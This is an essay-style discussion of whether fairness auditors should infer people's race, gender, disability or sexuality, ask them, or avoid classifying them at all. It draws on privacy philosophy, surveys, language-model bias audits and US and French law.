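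A label can change the person it describes only if it reaches them in some way. LinkedIn encrypts its estimates of members' race and deletes them after use, so members cannot start to conform to an estimate or try to avoid it. The danger is greater when a company acts on its labels, for example by changing which advertisements people see. Even an audit that keeps individual labels secret can publish group figures, and readers may take these as a description of what the group is like. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments. Labels have had such effects on a larger scale through the census. Hanna and colleagues cite historical work showing that the census helps draw the boundaries between the racial groups it counts.

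### Disability as a symptom or a barrier

For disability, the dispute about essentialism is between the medical model and the social model. Under the medical model, a disability is a condition of a person's body or mind, which a clinician can diagnose. The social model, which British disability activists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, distinguishes an impairment from a disability. Being unable to walk is an impairment, and the disability is the exclusion that results when buildings have stairs and no ramp, or when employers assume that a wheelchair user cannot do the job.

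Inferring disability from symptoms assumes the medical model. The classifier that looked for Parkinson's disease in search-engine logs relied on tremor in people's mouse movements and on queries about shaking hands. These signals make sense for early diagnosis, but as audit labels they are a poor guide to who faces a barrier. A person with a tremor may manage well on a website with large buttons, while someone with no diagnosis may be unable to hit small ones.

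An auditor who follows the social model can look for the barrier itself. They might check whether people who navigate by keyboard or enlarge the text abandon a form more often than others, and at which step. This requires no guess about anyone's body, and it shows the company what to fix.

The social model cannot replace the medical one entirely. Disabled critics of the model have pointed out that pain and fatigue would remain in a world without barriers. Some discrimination is also based on the diagnosis itself. An insurer with an accessible website can still refuse people with Parkinson's disease, and an auditor can detect this only by knowing who has the disease or seems to have it. In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act protects both people who have a disability and people whom others merely regard as having an impairment.

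### Rules about how people write

Guessing a person's group is open to the charge of stereotyping because it relies on generalisations about groups. A clue can change the estimate of someone's group only if it is more common in one group than in another. An auditor who gave up all such generalisations could base guesses only on each group's share of the population. It is therefore more useful to ask which generalisations an auditor relies on, and for whom they are wrong.

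Inferring race from a surname assumes little about what people are like, because it relies on how people who share the name answered the census. But its errors can reflect history. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that governments forced Indigenous people in the United States, Canada and Australia to take Western names. An auditor who treats a Western name as a sign that someone is white therefore misses Indigenous people because of an earlier attempt to erase them. The gender associated with a first name also depends on place. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany.

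Rules about writing and behaviour are more objectionable because they concern members' interests and abilities. *DAIQ*, the audit of 18 language models, documents them in detail. Its team took 234 ordinary questions about education, finance, health care, hospitality, media and technology, and removed any with a name, pronoun or cultural reference that might point to the author, leaving 212. One asked what to know before going on a cruise. The prompt told each model to look for clues about the person asking and pick the best option for gender (male or female), race (white or Black), income (low or high), location (urban or rural) and education (low or high), with reasons. The team then counted how often each model named a group when it could have declined.

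GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a group almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Size did not explain the difference, since some mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones. How often a model guessed could also vary by attribute. Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education for over 95% of the questions.

The guesses leaned heavily towards white, urban, well-off and highly educated people, and most models' guesses also leaned towards male. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53, while Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "male" for 57 and "female" for 82. The models linked "female" to caregiving, empathy and planning, and "male" to technical vocabulary and an analytical tone. A guess of "female" usually came with an explanation, but a guess of "male" often had none beyond being called a neutral assumption. For a question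 about a cruise, one guess was a white, well-off woman, because women supposedly plan ahead and cruise passengers are mostly white.

### What a forced guess can show

The prompt did not offer "unknown" as an option, so a model that wrote "male" was partly following instructions. The results do not show that a model would speculate about its users unprompted, or that it was confident in its answer. They also do not measure accuracy, because no question had a known author. Always answering "white" is not clear evidence of a stereotype either. If the only options are white and Black, and the author is assumed to be American, "white" is more likely to be correct.

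The experiment does show which assumptions a model uses when it has to choose. The number of white people in America cannot explain why a model guesses that a question about caring for a patient comes from a woman and one about cybersecurity comes from a man. Those guesses depend on assumptions about what women and men do. GPT-5's refusals also show that a model can decline to guess even when it isn't explicitly given that option.

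In a second run, the prompt allowed "Unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. Guesses about race and gender almost disappeared, although many models still inferred a high level of education. Because both instructions changed at once, it is unclear which one caused the drop. An auditor who uses a language model to label users and requires an answer for each one will get a dataset full of default labels, with "men" including everyone whose gender the model could not infer.

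Real conversations contain more clues than these questions, but often too few to infer a person's group. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, about 7,500 conversations between chatbots and people who had stated their own demographics. Asked to pick each person's group, Kimi did better than always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. It named "male", "native speaker" and ages 18 to 34 too often. This task is much harder than the one in which Llama read people's entire ChatGPT histories. The result suggests that an auditor with a single conversation per user would mostly be recording the model's assumptions.

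A model's assumptions about a person's group can also affect them when nobody asks for a label. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models to recommend films in matched conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Hints that the user was Black, or a child, changed all five models' recommendations, while hints that the user was white changed none. One likely explanation is that the models were already answering as if the user were white, which fits the defaults reported in *DAIQ*.

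### How far the replies reach

Defenders of inference have three main replies. The simplest is that a category can be socially made and still affect how people are treated. Money is also a social creation, yet economists still have good reason to measure poverty. Hanna and colleagues agree, and they consider comparisons of results by race useful. They reject a proposal to replace racial categories in machine learning with clusters that software derives from patterns such as residential segregation, partly because people would read the clusters as race anyway, and partly because a measure built on housing might not suit policing or schools.

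The reply justifies measuring a gap between groups, but the auditor still has to explain it. Mihaljević and colleagues discuss a study in which some of them inferred gender from names for about 150,000 mathematicians and found that women left academia at higher rates and published less in prestigious journals. They still thought the inference was worth making, since academia does not treat women and men alike, but they warn that someone could use the finding that women publish less to justify having few women professors. The tax study explained its gap well by tracing much of it to the agency's choice of which errors to pursue. Had it reported only that Black claimants make more mistakes about credits, it would have encouraged readers to blame the claimants.

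A second reply is that an audit may need to know how others see people, which requires no claim about what those people are. Hanna and colleagues recommend using observed race to study discrimination, and Andrus and Villeneuve think that labels from an observer can suit audits where bias follows perceived race or gender. When a recruiter rejects an applicant because of the impression her name gives, the auditor has to reconstruct that impression, so the stereotype the auditor records is the recruiter's.

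The defence that a guess measures perceived race works for Airbnb hosts and recruiters, but much less well for the tax agency, whose software did not use race to select returns. It is also a poor defence of BISG, whose probabilities come from census answers and so estimate how people with a given surname and address describe themselves. An auditor who wants to know what race a recruiter perceives should ask a sample of people what race they associate with each name. Gautam and colleagues criticise studies that make the opposite mistake and test guesses about people's gender against annotators' opinions. Even where perception is the right thing to measure, a trans woman whom the auditor records as "perceived male" may find the record hurtful.

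Finally, defenders can say that a probability assigns no essence. When BISG gives someone a 0.75 probability of belonging to a group, it means that three out of four people with that surname in that district belong to it. This describes a set of people and leaves open which group any one of them belongs to. The reply works for audits that average the probabilities, but it fails once someone turns them into labels, as in the commercial file of North Carolina voters that undercounted Black voters by 28%. It also doesn't address which categories the tool uses. A tool that divides the probability between "male" and "female" gives a non-binary person zero probability of being non-binary, whatever the evidence.

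Nor do probabilities remove the effect of a stereotype. Suppose 100 women and 100 men use a chatbot, and 40 of the women and 80 of the men ask technical questions. The auditor knows these proportions, and so gives each technical user a probability of 1/3 of being a woman and everyone else a probability of 60/80, or 0.75. Now suppose the chatbot talks down to every woman who asks a technical question and to nobody else. The true rates are 40% for women and 0% for men. The weighted estimator gives:

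Women: (40 × 1/3) ÷ 100 = about 13%

Men: (40 × 2/3) ÷ 100 = about 27%

The audit would report that the chatbot treats men worse, even though every probability in it is correct and nobody has assigned anyone a gender. The error arises because the harm fell on the women whose writing did not fit the rule, and the estimator counted them mostly as men. An auditor could discover this only by checking the result against users who had stated their own gender, as the tax researchers checked theirs against voter records.

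## The case for asking people instead of inferring

An auditor who checks estimates of gender against what users say about themselves already treats the users' answers as the standard. Advocates of self-identification think the audit should start with those answers. They believe people should decide whether an organisation holds a belief about their race, gender or disability, so the organisation should ask, explain why it wants to know, and accept a refusal.

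This complaint is about permission, so it would apply even if the company labelled everyone correctly and used a relatively inoffensive method, such as a list of surnames.

Taken strictly, the principle allows sources other than self-identification. If what matters is that a woman decides, she can also decide to let a company estimate her race from her name. The principle rules out estimating someone's race without permission, most clearly when that person saw the question and declined to answer it. Yet Andrus and Villeneuve note that practitioners often use inference to fill in missing entries in a dataset. Some of those entries will be missing because people refused to answer.

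### What people agreed to when they gave their name

The most familiar argument is based on a view of privacy as control. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) adopt a version of this view from the philosopher Andrei Marmor. He grounds the right to privacy in people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. A man might tell his friends about his hearing loss but not mention it at work. If his employer works it out from his caption settings, he has lost that choice, even if the employer never acts on it. But Marmor claims only "reasonable" control, because nobody can or should fully determine how others see them. A customer cannot demand that a shop assistant not notice she is a woman. So this argument needs a further test for which inferences go too far.

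Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues that the flow of information should follow the norms of the setting in which people shared it, a principle she calls contextual integrity. Those norms depend on the type of information, who sends and receives it, and the terms of the exchange. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

Suppose a borrower gives a lender her surname and address so that it can check her credit and send her statements. If the lender's compliance team then uses them to estimate the probability that she is Black, the information stays within the same company, but its type and purpose have changed. Whether that breaks a norm depends on what borrowers and lenders accept. In Britain, recruitment is the one area where organisations routinely collect demographic data to check for bias. *Enabling responsible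 access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* cites research in which 77% of the public were not concerned about sharing theirs when applying for a job. People were most reluctant to share it with big technology and social media companies.

Contextual integrity does not rule out all inference. It might allow a bank to estimate race if customers know that regulators expect such checks, but not allow a social network to do the same. It could also count against asking, since a question about ethnicity on a pizza delivery form would surprise most customers. Its weakness here is that many people have never heard of a fairness audit, so there may be no settled norm to apply.

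People can usually correct the address a company holds, but the law gives them much less say over what the company infers from it. To close this gap, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a right to reasonable inferences in 2019. It would cover high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy, damage a reputation or inform important decisions despite being hard to verify. The organisation would have to show in advance that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to its purpose, and that the method is reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

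A lender that uses BISG to test for discrimination might well satisfy this right. A company that infers gender from whether people ask about Linux probably would not, because a stereotype is a poor basis for inference even when it predicts fairly well. But the right requires an organisation to give reasons without requiring it to get consent, so it supports careful inference more than it supports asking.

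### Whether a conclusion from public facts can be private

Organisations that infer things about people often defend themselves by saying they used only what those people had made public. In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched Radar, an app that monitored the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when someone seemed to be in distress. The charity neither told nor asked the people who wrote the tweets, explaining that because the tweets were public, "user privacy is not an issue". Members of the public started a petition against the app within a couple of days, and the charity permanently withdrew it nine days after the launch. Radar passed on its guesses about particular people, which a fairness audit need not do, but an auditor who works from names and addresses would have to rely on much the same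 defence.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the defence its best-known form in 1975. She argued that someone who leaves a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it waives her right to privacy over it, even if she doesn't mean to. Rumbold and Wilson think that, by the same reasoning, she would also waive her right over anything a viewer could infer from the picture. They reject this reasoning because people waive rights only on purpose. For example, a driver who carelessly leaves her keys in her car still owns the car.

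Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. To encourage people to donate their DNA to research, she posts her own on the internet, not realising that a specialist can detect the disorder in it. Brian, a researcher, detects it and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her illness, so they conclude that Brian violated her right to privacy. By the same reasoning, someone who gives a website her surname and city has not thereby agreed to disclose her race.

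This seems to forbid too much, since people draw conclusions about one another all the time. Rumbold and Wilson accept that some of these conclusions infringe privacy. If you know your sister is trying to hide that she has lost her job, you infringe her privacy by working it out from her behaviour. They make an exception for conclusions that nobody could avoid. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, one mouthful of his cooking may show that he did not. The exception helps individuals far more than organisations, because a shop assistant cannot help noticing a customer's apparent gender, but a company that runs BISG has chosen to do so.

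Rumbold and Wilson do not extend the right to information that was never private, so the argument is strongest for an undisclosed disability, a person's sexuality or the fact that someone is transgender. It is weakest for race, which auditors infer most often, because most Black Americans do not hide their race from the people they meet. Someone who is open about her race in person may still not want her lender to know it, but she would do better to appeal to the norms of lending than to secrecy.

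Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite rule, that people can infer anything they like from legitimately obtained information without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith does not know that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, and would prefer Tom not to know about his, but Tom infers it. Mainz finds it hard to see how this could wrong Smith, since each step was innocent and merely having a thought could otherwise violate someone's rights. He applies the same rule to a data scientist who trains a model on public data and predicts from his neighbour's pickup truck that the neighbour votes Republican.

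Mainz's rule allows companies less than it first appears to, because it protects only inferences from information they obtained legitimately, and he is willing to concede that companies and governments obtained much of theirs in other ways. He also suggests that if Tom had asked about the dialysis to find out about the kidneys, knowing that Smith did not see the connection, Tom would be deceiving Smith. A company that requires a first name on a form because it plans to infer gender, and does not say so, seems to be in the same position. The point about thoughts is also weak here, because a company that runs an audit does more than think when it computes an estimate and uses it.

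An auditor who uses BISG can also argue that she never learns anyone's race, only how probable each race is. The political theorist Lauritz Munch argues that this makes less difference than it seems. He compares X-raying someone's safe, which reveals what is inside, with predicting the contents from statistics, which gives only a degree of confidence. One reason the X-ray is wrong is that someone might abuse the information, and this can apply to the prediction too. A landlord who does not want gay tenants, for example, will turn away a man who is very probably gay without waiting for proof. Munch concludes that some statistical inferences violate privacy as seriously as direct snooping does, and suggests that people may have an interest in "credal privacy", meaning privacy about what others consider probable.

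If Munch is right, the defence that a probability doesn't assign anyone an essence helps against the charge of essentialism but not against the charge of intrusion. Mainz replies that his rule explains why people tend to object to the X-ray and not to the statistics, since the snoop who uses the X-ray obtained the information illegitimately. Munch does not say which predictions are wrong, because that depends on why privacy matters. If it matters because of the risk of abuse, an estimate that a company encrypts and soon deletes is a much smaller intrusion than one it keeps on file. But if it matters because people should control how they present themselves, even an estimate that is soon deleted may be objectionable.

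### What other people's answers give away

Barocas and Levy (2020) show in *Privacy Dependencies* that one person's answer often reveals information about others, although organisations that rely on consent usually assume it concerns only the person who gave it. An observer can learn about someone from what her relatives or friends disclose, or from what is known about people who resemble her. Disclosures can also show who differs from the usual pattern.

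Answers to a fairness audit survey can let others make inferences about people who didn't answer. If one of two brothers states his ethnicity, the company can guess the other's. The company can also use members' answers to estimate the race of members with similar names who refused. BISG works because millions of people answered the census. If nearly everyone in an office ticks "heterosexual", a manager may draw conclusions about someone who leaves the question blank. Genetic data also exposes people who never gave permission. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, genetics companies ask permission only from the person whose profile they process, although police now search those profiles for that person's distant relatives.

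Munch and Mainz disagree with each other about inference, but in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* they agree that people who answer do not usually wrong those who refuse. They consider identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter learns from a genetic test that he is prone to a heart disease and announces it on social media. Carl is furious, because he took a similar test years ago and told no one, knowing the result would expose Peter too. Munch and Mainz do not choose between the brothers, but they doubt that the case can support a general rule. A right should not impose duties that depend on facts people cannot know. Peter could have known whom his post would expose, but a woman who ticks a box about her ethnicity cannot know what a company will later infer about strangers.

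If the people who answer are not responsible for how their answers are used to label others, the company is. To respect refusals, it would have to avoid using some members' answers to label the rest. This is a problem for careful auditors, who test their estimates against the answers of people who stated their own group. The test labels nobody who refused, but if the estimates pass, the company will probably use them to label the people who did.

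### When a correct guess does the damage

Queer people may have more to fear from a correct guess than from a mistaken one. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021), a paper by DeepMind researchers, discusses outing, which means exposing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. Outing can cause distress and make people lose their jobs or education. Where queer people face persecution, it can lead to torture or murder. In many countries that punish homosexuality, the authorities already use social media and dating apps to find or entrap people. Organised campaigns to out people have driven some to suicide.

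Auditors can try to avoid mislabelling people by making their estimates more accurate, but for a trait like sexual orientation, accuracy increases the danger. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University trained a model on 35,326 photographs of faces to guess people's sexual orientation, and reported high accuracy. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in the study. Tomasev and colleagues still think accurate predictions are plausible in the near future, especially from what people do online, where advertisers have already mapped "queer interests" to increase sales. A hostile government could run an accurate model on a whole population to identify queer people and target them.

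An audit does not out anyone if it averages its estimates and then deletes the individual ones. But a company that develops a good way to estimate sexual orientation has created a tool that others may want to use, and the company's users have no say in whether that tool exists.

The risk of outing people is only a partial argument for asking, because a truthful answer stored on an employer's server can out someone as surely as a guess can. People who are asked can leave the box empty or lie, but those in danger have good reason to do either, which makes the data worse. Tomasev and colleagues call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics" because records of them are often missing and some of what they describe may be impossible to measure. For example, a teenager who is unsure of her orientation has no correct answer to give. They therefore call for ways to make systems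 fairer without knowing who belongs to which group.

### Screen readers and the people who use them

Disabled people and the specialists who work on their behalf do not always want the same protection. If a website could detect screen readers, it could count how often their users fail to complete a purchase. Detection would also reveal that a particular visitor is probably blind or has low vision.

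In January 2014, WebAIM, an organisation that promotes accessible websites, surveyed screen reader users about letting websites detect their screen readers. It received 1,465 responses (*Screen Reader User Survey #5 Results*, 2014). About 78% of respondents were very or somewhat comfortable with detection, and 86.5% were comfortable if it made the site more accessible. According to Roselli's *On Screen Reader Detection* (2014), 55.4% of disabled respondents were very comfortable with it, compared with 31.4% of respondents without disabilities.

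The survey results dismayed many specialists. In *Why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing*, Zehe, an experienced user of assistive technology who also represented a browser maker, thought the results should have been the other way around. The accessibility site Web Axe opposed a draft from the web's main standards body that would have let websites detect whether a visitor uses a screen reader. It objected on privacy grounds and predicted that developers would build separate text-only sites, which had not worked before. A contributor to WebAIM's mailing list defended the survey, conceding that the question had not described how sites might use the information but calling the results "rather definitive".

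Users were warier of detection five years later. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results* (2019), 62.5% of 1,224 respondents were comfortable with it, rising to 72.9% if it improved access. WebAIM did not control who took part in either survey, so some of the fall may come from a different mix of respondents. The 2019 results also support the warning about separate sites, since 45% of respondents seldom or never used a text-only or screen reader version when a site offered one.

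Browser makers have in effect sided with the specialists. The information that browsers routinely send to websites does not show whether someone uses a screen reader, as the developer Karl Groves notes. Browsers do tell websites when a user has asked for less animation or stronger contrast, but these settings reveal much less about disability than screen reader use would, because many people without a disability choose them too.

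If the person concerned should decide whether websites can detect their screen reader, a browser setting they could turn on for sites they trust would be better than either secret detection or hiding screen readers from every website. Nearly a quarter of respondents in 2019 were uncomfortable with detection even if it would help them, and the majority cannot consent for them. But hiding screen readers from every website would take that choice away from people who would gladly reveal theirs. The survey is better evidence for such a setting than for secret detection because it asked how people felt about "allowing" websites to know, though it did not ask about audits.

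Browsers don't disclose to websites whether a visitor uses a screen reader, but a company that receives requests to describe images every day can now make a good guess. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) includes no question about detection, but it reports that 60% of respondents commonly used AI to generate descriptions of images.

### What asking better could achieve

Surveys of the wider public suggest that people care who wants the information and what it is for. In the British poll mentioned earlier, far more people accepted giving their data to an outside body that checks for fairness than accepted having their characteristics guessed. A separate 2022 survey found that 65% would be comfortable giving the government demographic data to check that its services treat groups fairly. *Social Risks of Use*, a guide from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology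 companies and civil-society groups, cites a survey in which most Facebook users were uncomfortable with sensitive attributes being used to decide what they see. That survey concerned treating individuals differently, so it is weak evidence about audits. None of these surveys is recent, and people who now confide in chatbots every day may answer differently.

The main objection to asking is that too few people answer, and that those who do are unlike those who don't. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 200 of 1,000 Black applicants and 100 of 1,000 white applicants. It then asks all 2,000 applicants to state their race. Black applicants whom it wrongly rejected trust it less, so only 5% of them answer, compared with 10% of everyone else. The lender hears from 90 Black and 100 white applicants, including 10 from each group whom it wrongly rejected. It would report error rates of 11% and 10%,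 a gap of one percentage point when the true gap is ten.

More answers alone would not fix this. If everyone became twice as likely to respond, the lender would hear from 180 Black and 200 white applicants, with 20 wrongly rejected in each group, and would report the same error rates as before. The lender needs the people it wrongly rejected to be as willing to answer as everyone else. One way is to ask before the decision, when nobody knows the outcome. If 10% of every group then answered, the lender would on average find the true error rates of 20% and 10%, though with so few answers chance could easily distort them. Applicants who expect discrimination may still decline to answer. Asking early also helps less on a site like LinkedIn, which ranks the same members repeatedly.

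The way companies ask also gives people little reason to agree. Partnership on AI argues that many users hand over data because they see no realistic alternative, and that clicking "accept all" on a banner is not meaningful consent. It wants organisations to state clearly what they will use the data for and who will see it, and later to report whether the data helped to find discrimination and ask people whether they still want to take part. It also objects that platforms sometimes ignore what users have told them about themselves when deciding how to treat them, which makes answering seem pointless. A company could also leave the asking to an independent organisation that holds the answers and returns only the results. In 2023 the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation knew of no organisation in the country offering this service.

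Andrus and Villeneuve explain that companies have a reason to avoid asking, because a question about race makes people think about their privacy, while an inference they never hear about does not. But they add that inference greatly increases the risk of a public backlash once people find out, as they did when Facebook inferred users' "ethnic affinity".

The UK centre thinks asking directly will remain the best option for many organisations. It would accept inference only in limited circumstances, for example when the estimate is a better guide to the bias than the person's actual group, when no one can identify individuals from it, or when there is no realistic alternative. A company can easily claim that it has no realistic alternative, but the claim is hard to check if the company has never asked its users, because it cannot know how many would have answered.

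Some organisations will ask well and still get too few answers for an audit. Anyone who thinks consent is always necessary must then accept that the audit cannot go ahead, even if discrimination continues. People who did answer also lose out, because there are too few of them to show how the organisation treats their group.

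## The case against sorting people by group at all

Supporters of anti-classification object to sorting people by group even when everyone has agreed to it. If a lender asked all its borrowers for their race, every one of them was happy to answer, and the lender used the answers only to check its own error rates, they would still object, though advocates of self-identification would not. They argue that sorting people by ancestry or sex denies that each person is an individual. They also argue that it keeps the groups apart, a causal claim that researchers can test.

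### Judged by ancestry

The best-known statement of the argument from dignity comes from *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), a U.S. Supreme Court case about an election in Hawaii. A state agency ran programmes for descendants of the people who lived on the islands in 1778, when Captain Cook arrived, and only those descendants could vote for its trustees. Rice, a citizen with no such ancestors, sued. The majority struck down the rule, although the state meant it to help a people who had lost most of their land. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that judging people by their ancestors instead of their merit and personal qualities "demeans the dignity and worth of a person", and that inquiring into someone's ancestors does not respect their unique personality.

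Hawaii argued that its rule concerned ancestry, not race. Kennedy answered that ancestry can be a proxy for race, and that Hawaii had used it as one. This also creates a problem for demographic inference methods such as BISG, which starts from a surname. Most people inherit their surnames, and an auditor looks at them only because they are a clue to race. On Kennedy's reasoning, she could not defend herself by saying that she had used only names and addresses.

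The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) relied on the same passage in *Students for Fair Admissions*, when it ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority held that a university that prefers applicants for their race assumes that people of one race think alike. It also criticised the universities' racial categories. Both universities put all Asian applicants in one group, so a shortage of South Asian students would not show if there were enough East Asian ones. North Carolina's lawyer could not say how the university classified applicants from the Middle East. BISG has the same problem because it puts Asians and Pacific Islanders in a single category. If a lender treated Chinese Americans well and Bangladeshi Americans badly, the average for the category could look fair.

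In the US, a government that treats people differently by race must show that it needs to do so for a compelling purpose, a test called strict scrutiny. The majority found that, outside university admissions, the Court had accepted only two such purposes: preventing serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and repairing specific discrimination that had broken the law. But nobody can repair discrimination before establishing that it happened, and for the US tax audits, that took a comparison by race. So even a strict opponent of racial classification has some reason to want the comparison.

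### Collecting data and using it

Both cases were about decisions that affected individuals (who could vote and who got a university place), whereas a fairness audit that only measures a gap makes no decision about anyone. Kennedy thought this difference mattered. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School Dist. No. 1* (2007), he voted to strike down plans in Seattle and Louisville that used pupils' race to assign some of them to schools. He objected that the government would have to decide who counts as white, and that a "state-mandated racial label" is inconsistent with people's dignity. But he listed "tracking enrollments, performance, and other statistics by race" among the things schools could do instead. He thought such measures would probably not need strict scrutiny, because schools can use them without telling each pupil that race defines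 them.

Justice Clarence Thomas has used broader language, writing that the government demeans everyone whenever it "places citizens on racial registers and makes race relevant" to who receives benefits or burdens. But even this sentence describes both recording people's race and using it to distribute benefits or burdens, and an audit that only measures does only the first.

In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), five US citizens challenged the census questions about race and ethnicity, which they had to answer or risk a fine of up to $100 for each one they left blank. One of them, Edgar Morales, was born in Mexico and called himself American, not Hispanic. They believed that the government deepened the country's divisions by categorising people, and that only removing the race question would stop officials from using race. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas,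 ruled that they had confused collecting data with using racial classifications to treat people differently. She conceded that many people would agree with their moral argument, but thought it was one for Congress. The National Health Law Program (2023), a US advocacy group, likewise calls collecting demographic data "an altogether different matter" from classifying people.

This distinction is a stronger defense of audits that use people's own answers than of audits that infer group membership. Kennedy complained of a label that a person "is powerless to change". Morales could at least choose his answer on the census form, but a borrower whom a lender estimates to be Hispanic has no say in the estimate and probably does not know about it.

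### The French objection to the statistic itself

Article 1 of the French constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the French parliament passed an immigration bill with a clause that would have let researchers process data on racial and ethnic origin to study discrimination and integration. The Constitutional Council struck down the clause that November. According to *Race Judicata*, the Council held that racial and ethnic origins are not objective criteria and conflict with Article 1.

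French republicans hold that the state deals with citizens and should not recognise racial groups among them at all, whereas American judges worry that a racial label hides the individual. On the French view, compiling statistics by race is wrong even if nobody acts on them. France therefore directs extra help to places instead of groups, for example through educational support and tax advantages for particular areas.

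The Council still allowed research on origins based on objective data, and the official commentary gave names, geographical origin and previous nationality as examples. French researchers can therefore use much of the data behind demographic inference, as long as they do not use it to assign people to racial categories.

The decision did not end the argument in France. Blum and Guerin (2008) describe researchers who wanted ethnic categories in official statistics to measure discrimination based on people's visible origins. They blamed the lack of such categories on an illusory republicanism that hid the population's diversity. Jugnot, in a paper for a colloquium of the national statistics office, traces the argument to a survey of immigrants and their children that INED, the national institute for demographic research, ran in the early 1990s. Demographers at INED did most of the arguing,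 at a time when the far right was gaining support. The argument resumed in 2007, when INED tried to record skin colour in a new survey. In March 2009 the government appointed a committee on measuring diversity under INED's director, François Héran. Sabbagh (2009) reports that some opponents of ethnic statistics immediately organised against the committee.

### When a classification demeans

Courts have said little about why classifying people demeans them. Two legal philosophers have tried to explain why, and neither condemns every use of racial categories.

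Hellman (2014) argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. For an act to demean people, it must express that they deserve less concern or respect than others, and whoever does it must have the power to put them down. What an act expresses depends on its setting. Seating teenagers at the back of a school bus and small children near the driver insults nobody, but the rule that sent Black passengers to the back of the bus in segregated Alabama was insulting. Hellman compares demeaning someone to giving an order, which also requires power. A boss can order an employee to do something, but an employee who tells the boss what to do is only being rude.

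A lender has power over its borrowers, so whether its audit demeans them depends on what the audit expresses. Estimating race to check whether Black borrowers pay more would normally express that it matters how the lender treats them. But an audit's method can express something worse. An auditor who counts technical questions as evidence that a user is a man relies on the idea that such questions are unusual for women, which has long helped keep women out of technical work. This could demean users even if they never found out. In Hellman's view, the city of Montgomery demeaned Rosa Parks when it told her to give up her seat, however little the order damaged her self-respect.

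Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) examines the Supreme Court's claim that racial classification fails to treat people as individuals. The Court means that it fails to respect them as individuals, which involves more than deciding case by case, as a football manager does when he sets a different training plan for each player. Eidelson thinks people deserve this respect because they are autonomous, able to shape their own lives through their choices. An employer judging an applicant should therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices she has made, if it is relevant and reasonably available. An employer who rejects a man for an old conviction and ignores clear evidence that he has reformed fails to do this.

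Eidelson concludes that respect never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant information, including a person's race. Respect sometimes requires paying attention to race. If teachers' prejudice has lowered a Black student's marks, an admissions officer who ignores her race will underestimate what she achieved.

An auditor who averages thousands of probabilities and then deletes them forms no view of what any borrower is like, so on Eidelson's main account the auditor disrespects nobody. The account does count against the common shortcut of inferring a user's gender from her writing when she has already stated it, just to avoid matching records, because the auditor ignores the best evidence available. Eidelson also sets aside worries about how people end up in a category, because these seem limited when people can identify themselves or leave the question blank, but inference removes both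 options.

Eidelson accepts that some acts, such as failing to make eye contact, can be disrespectful only because of a shared convention. If most people regard a guess about their race as an insult, an organisation has some reason not to guess, even if the guess wrongs nobody in any deeper way. Such a convention may exist, since far fewer people in the British poll described earlier accepted having their characteristics inferred than accepted stating them. Eidelson thinks a convention like this can be regrettable when it hinders something valuable. He wants judges who enforce it to avoid language that strengthens it, such as comparing affirmative action with apartheid.

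The objection gets stronger as an organisation moves from measuring to acting. The plan to send Ally refunds to borrowers with a high probability of being Black or Hispanic made a benefit depend on an individual's race, which is the kind of treatment the Court condemned. Meta adjusts ad delivery using an estimate for the whole audience, which is closer to drawing school boundaries with general knowledge of who lives where, a practice Kennedy would allow.

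The argument from dignity is persuasive against some uses of inferred race, but it is weak against a statistic alone unless one shares the French view of citizenship. An opponent of such statistics can still argue that they harm society without wronging any one person. Eidelson treats the worry that racial classification is divisive as a separate argument and mostly leaves it aside, but for an audit that only measures, that worry matters more than the argument from dignity.

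### A premise shared with critical theorists

Kennedy warned that making race matter now, so that it might not matter later, could entrench the prejudice it is meant to overcome. Critical race theorists, who seldom agree with him about law, share part of this worry. Hanna and colleagues, who see race as a relation between groups, also argue that the census helps create the racial boundaries it records.

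The two sides draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about what else maintains the groups. If official categories do much to maintain race, abandoning them should let it fade. Critical theorists think lenders, schools, police and employers would sort people even without official categories, so a state that stopped counting would only lose information about the results. They want auditors to keep counting and to explain each gap by how institutions treat people. The premise both sides share is too vague to test as it stands. It could mean that publishing a gap hardens readers' attitudes, or that asking people their race makes them think more in racial terms, and either could be true without the other.

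### What people do with a published gap

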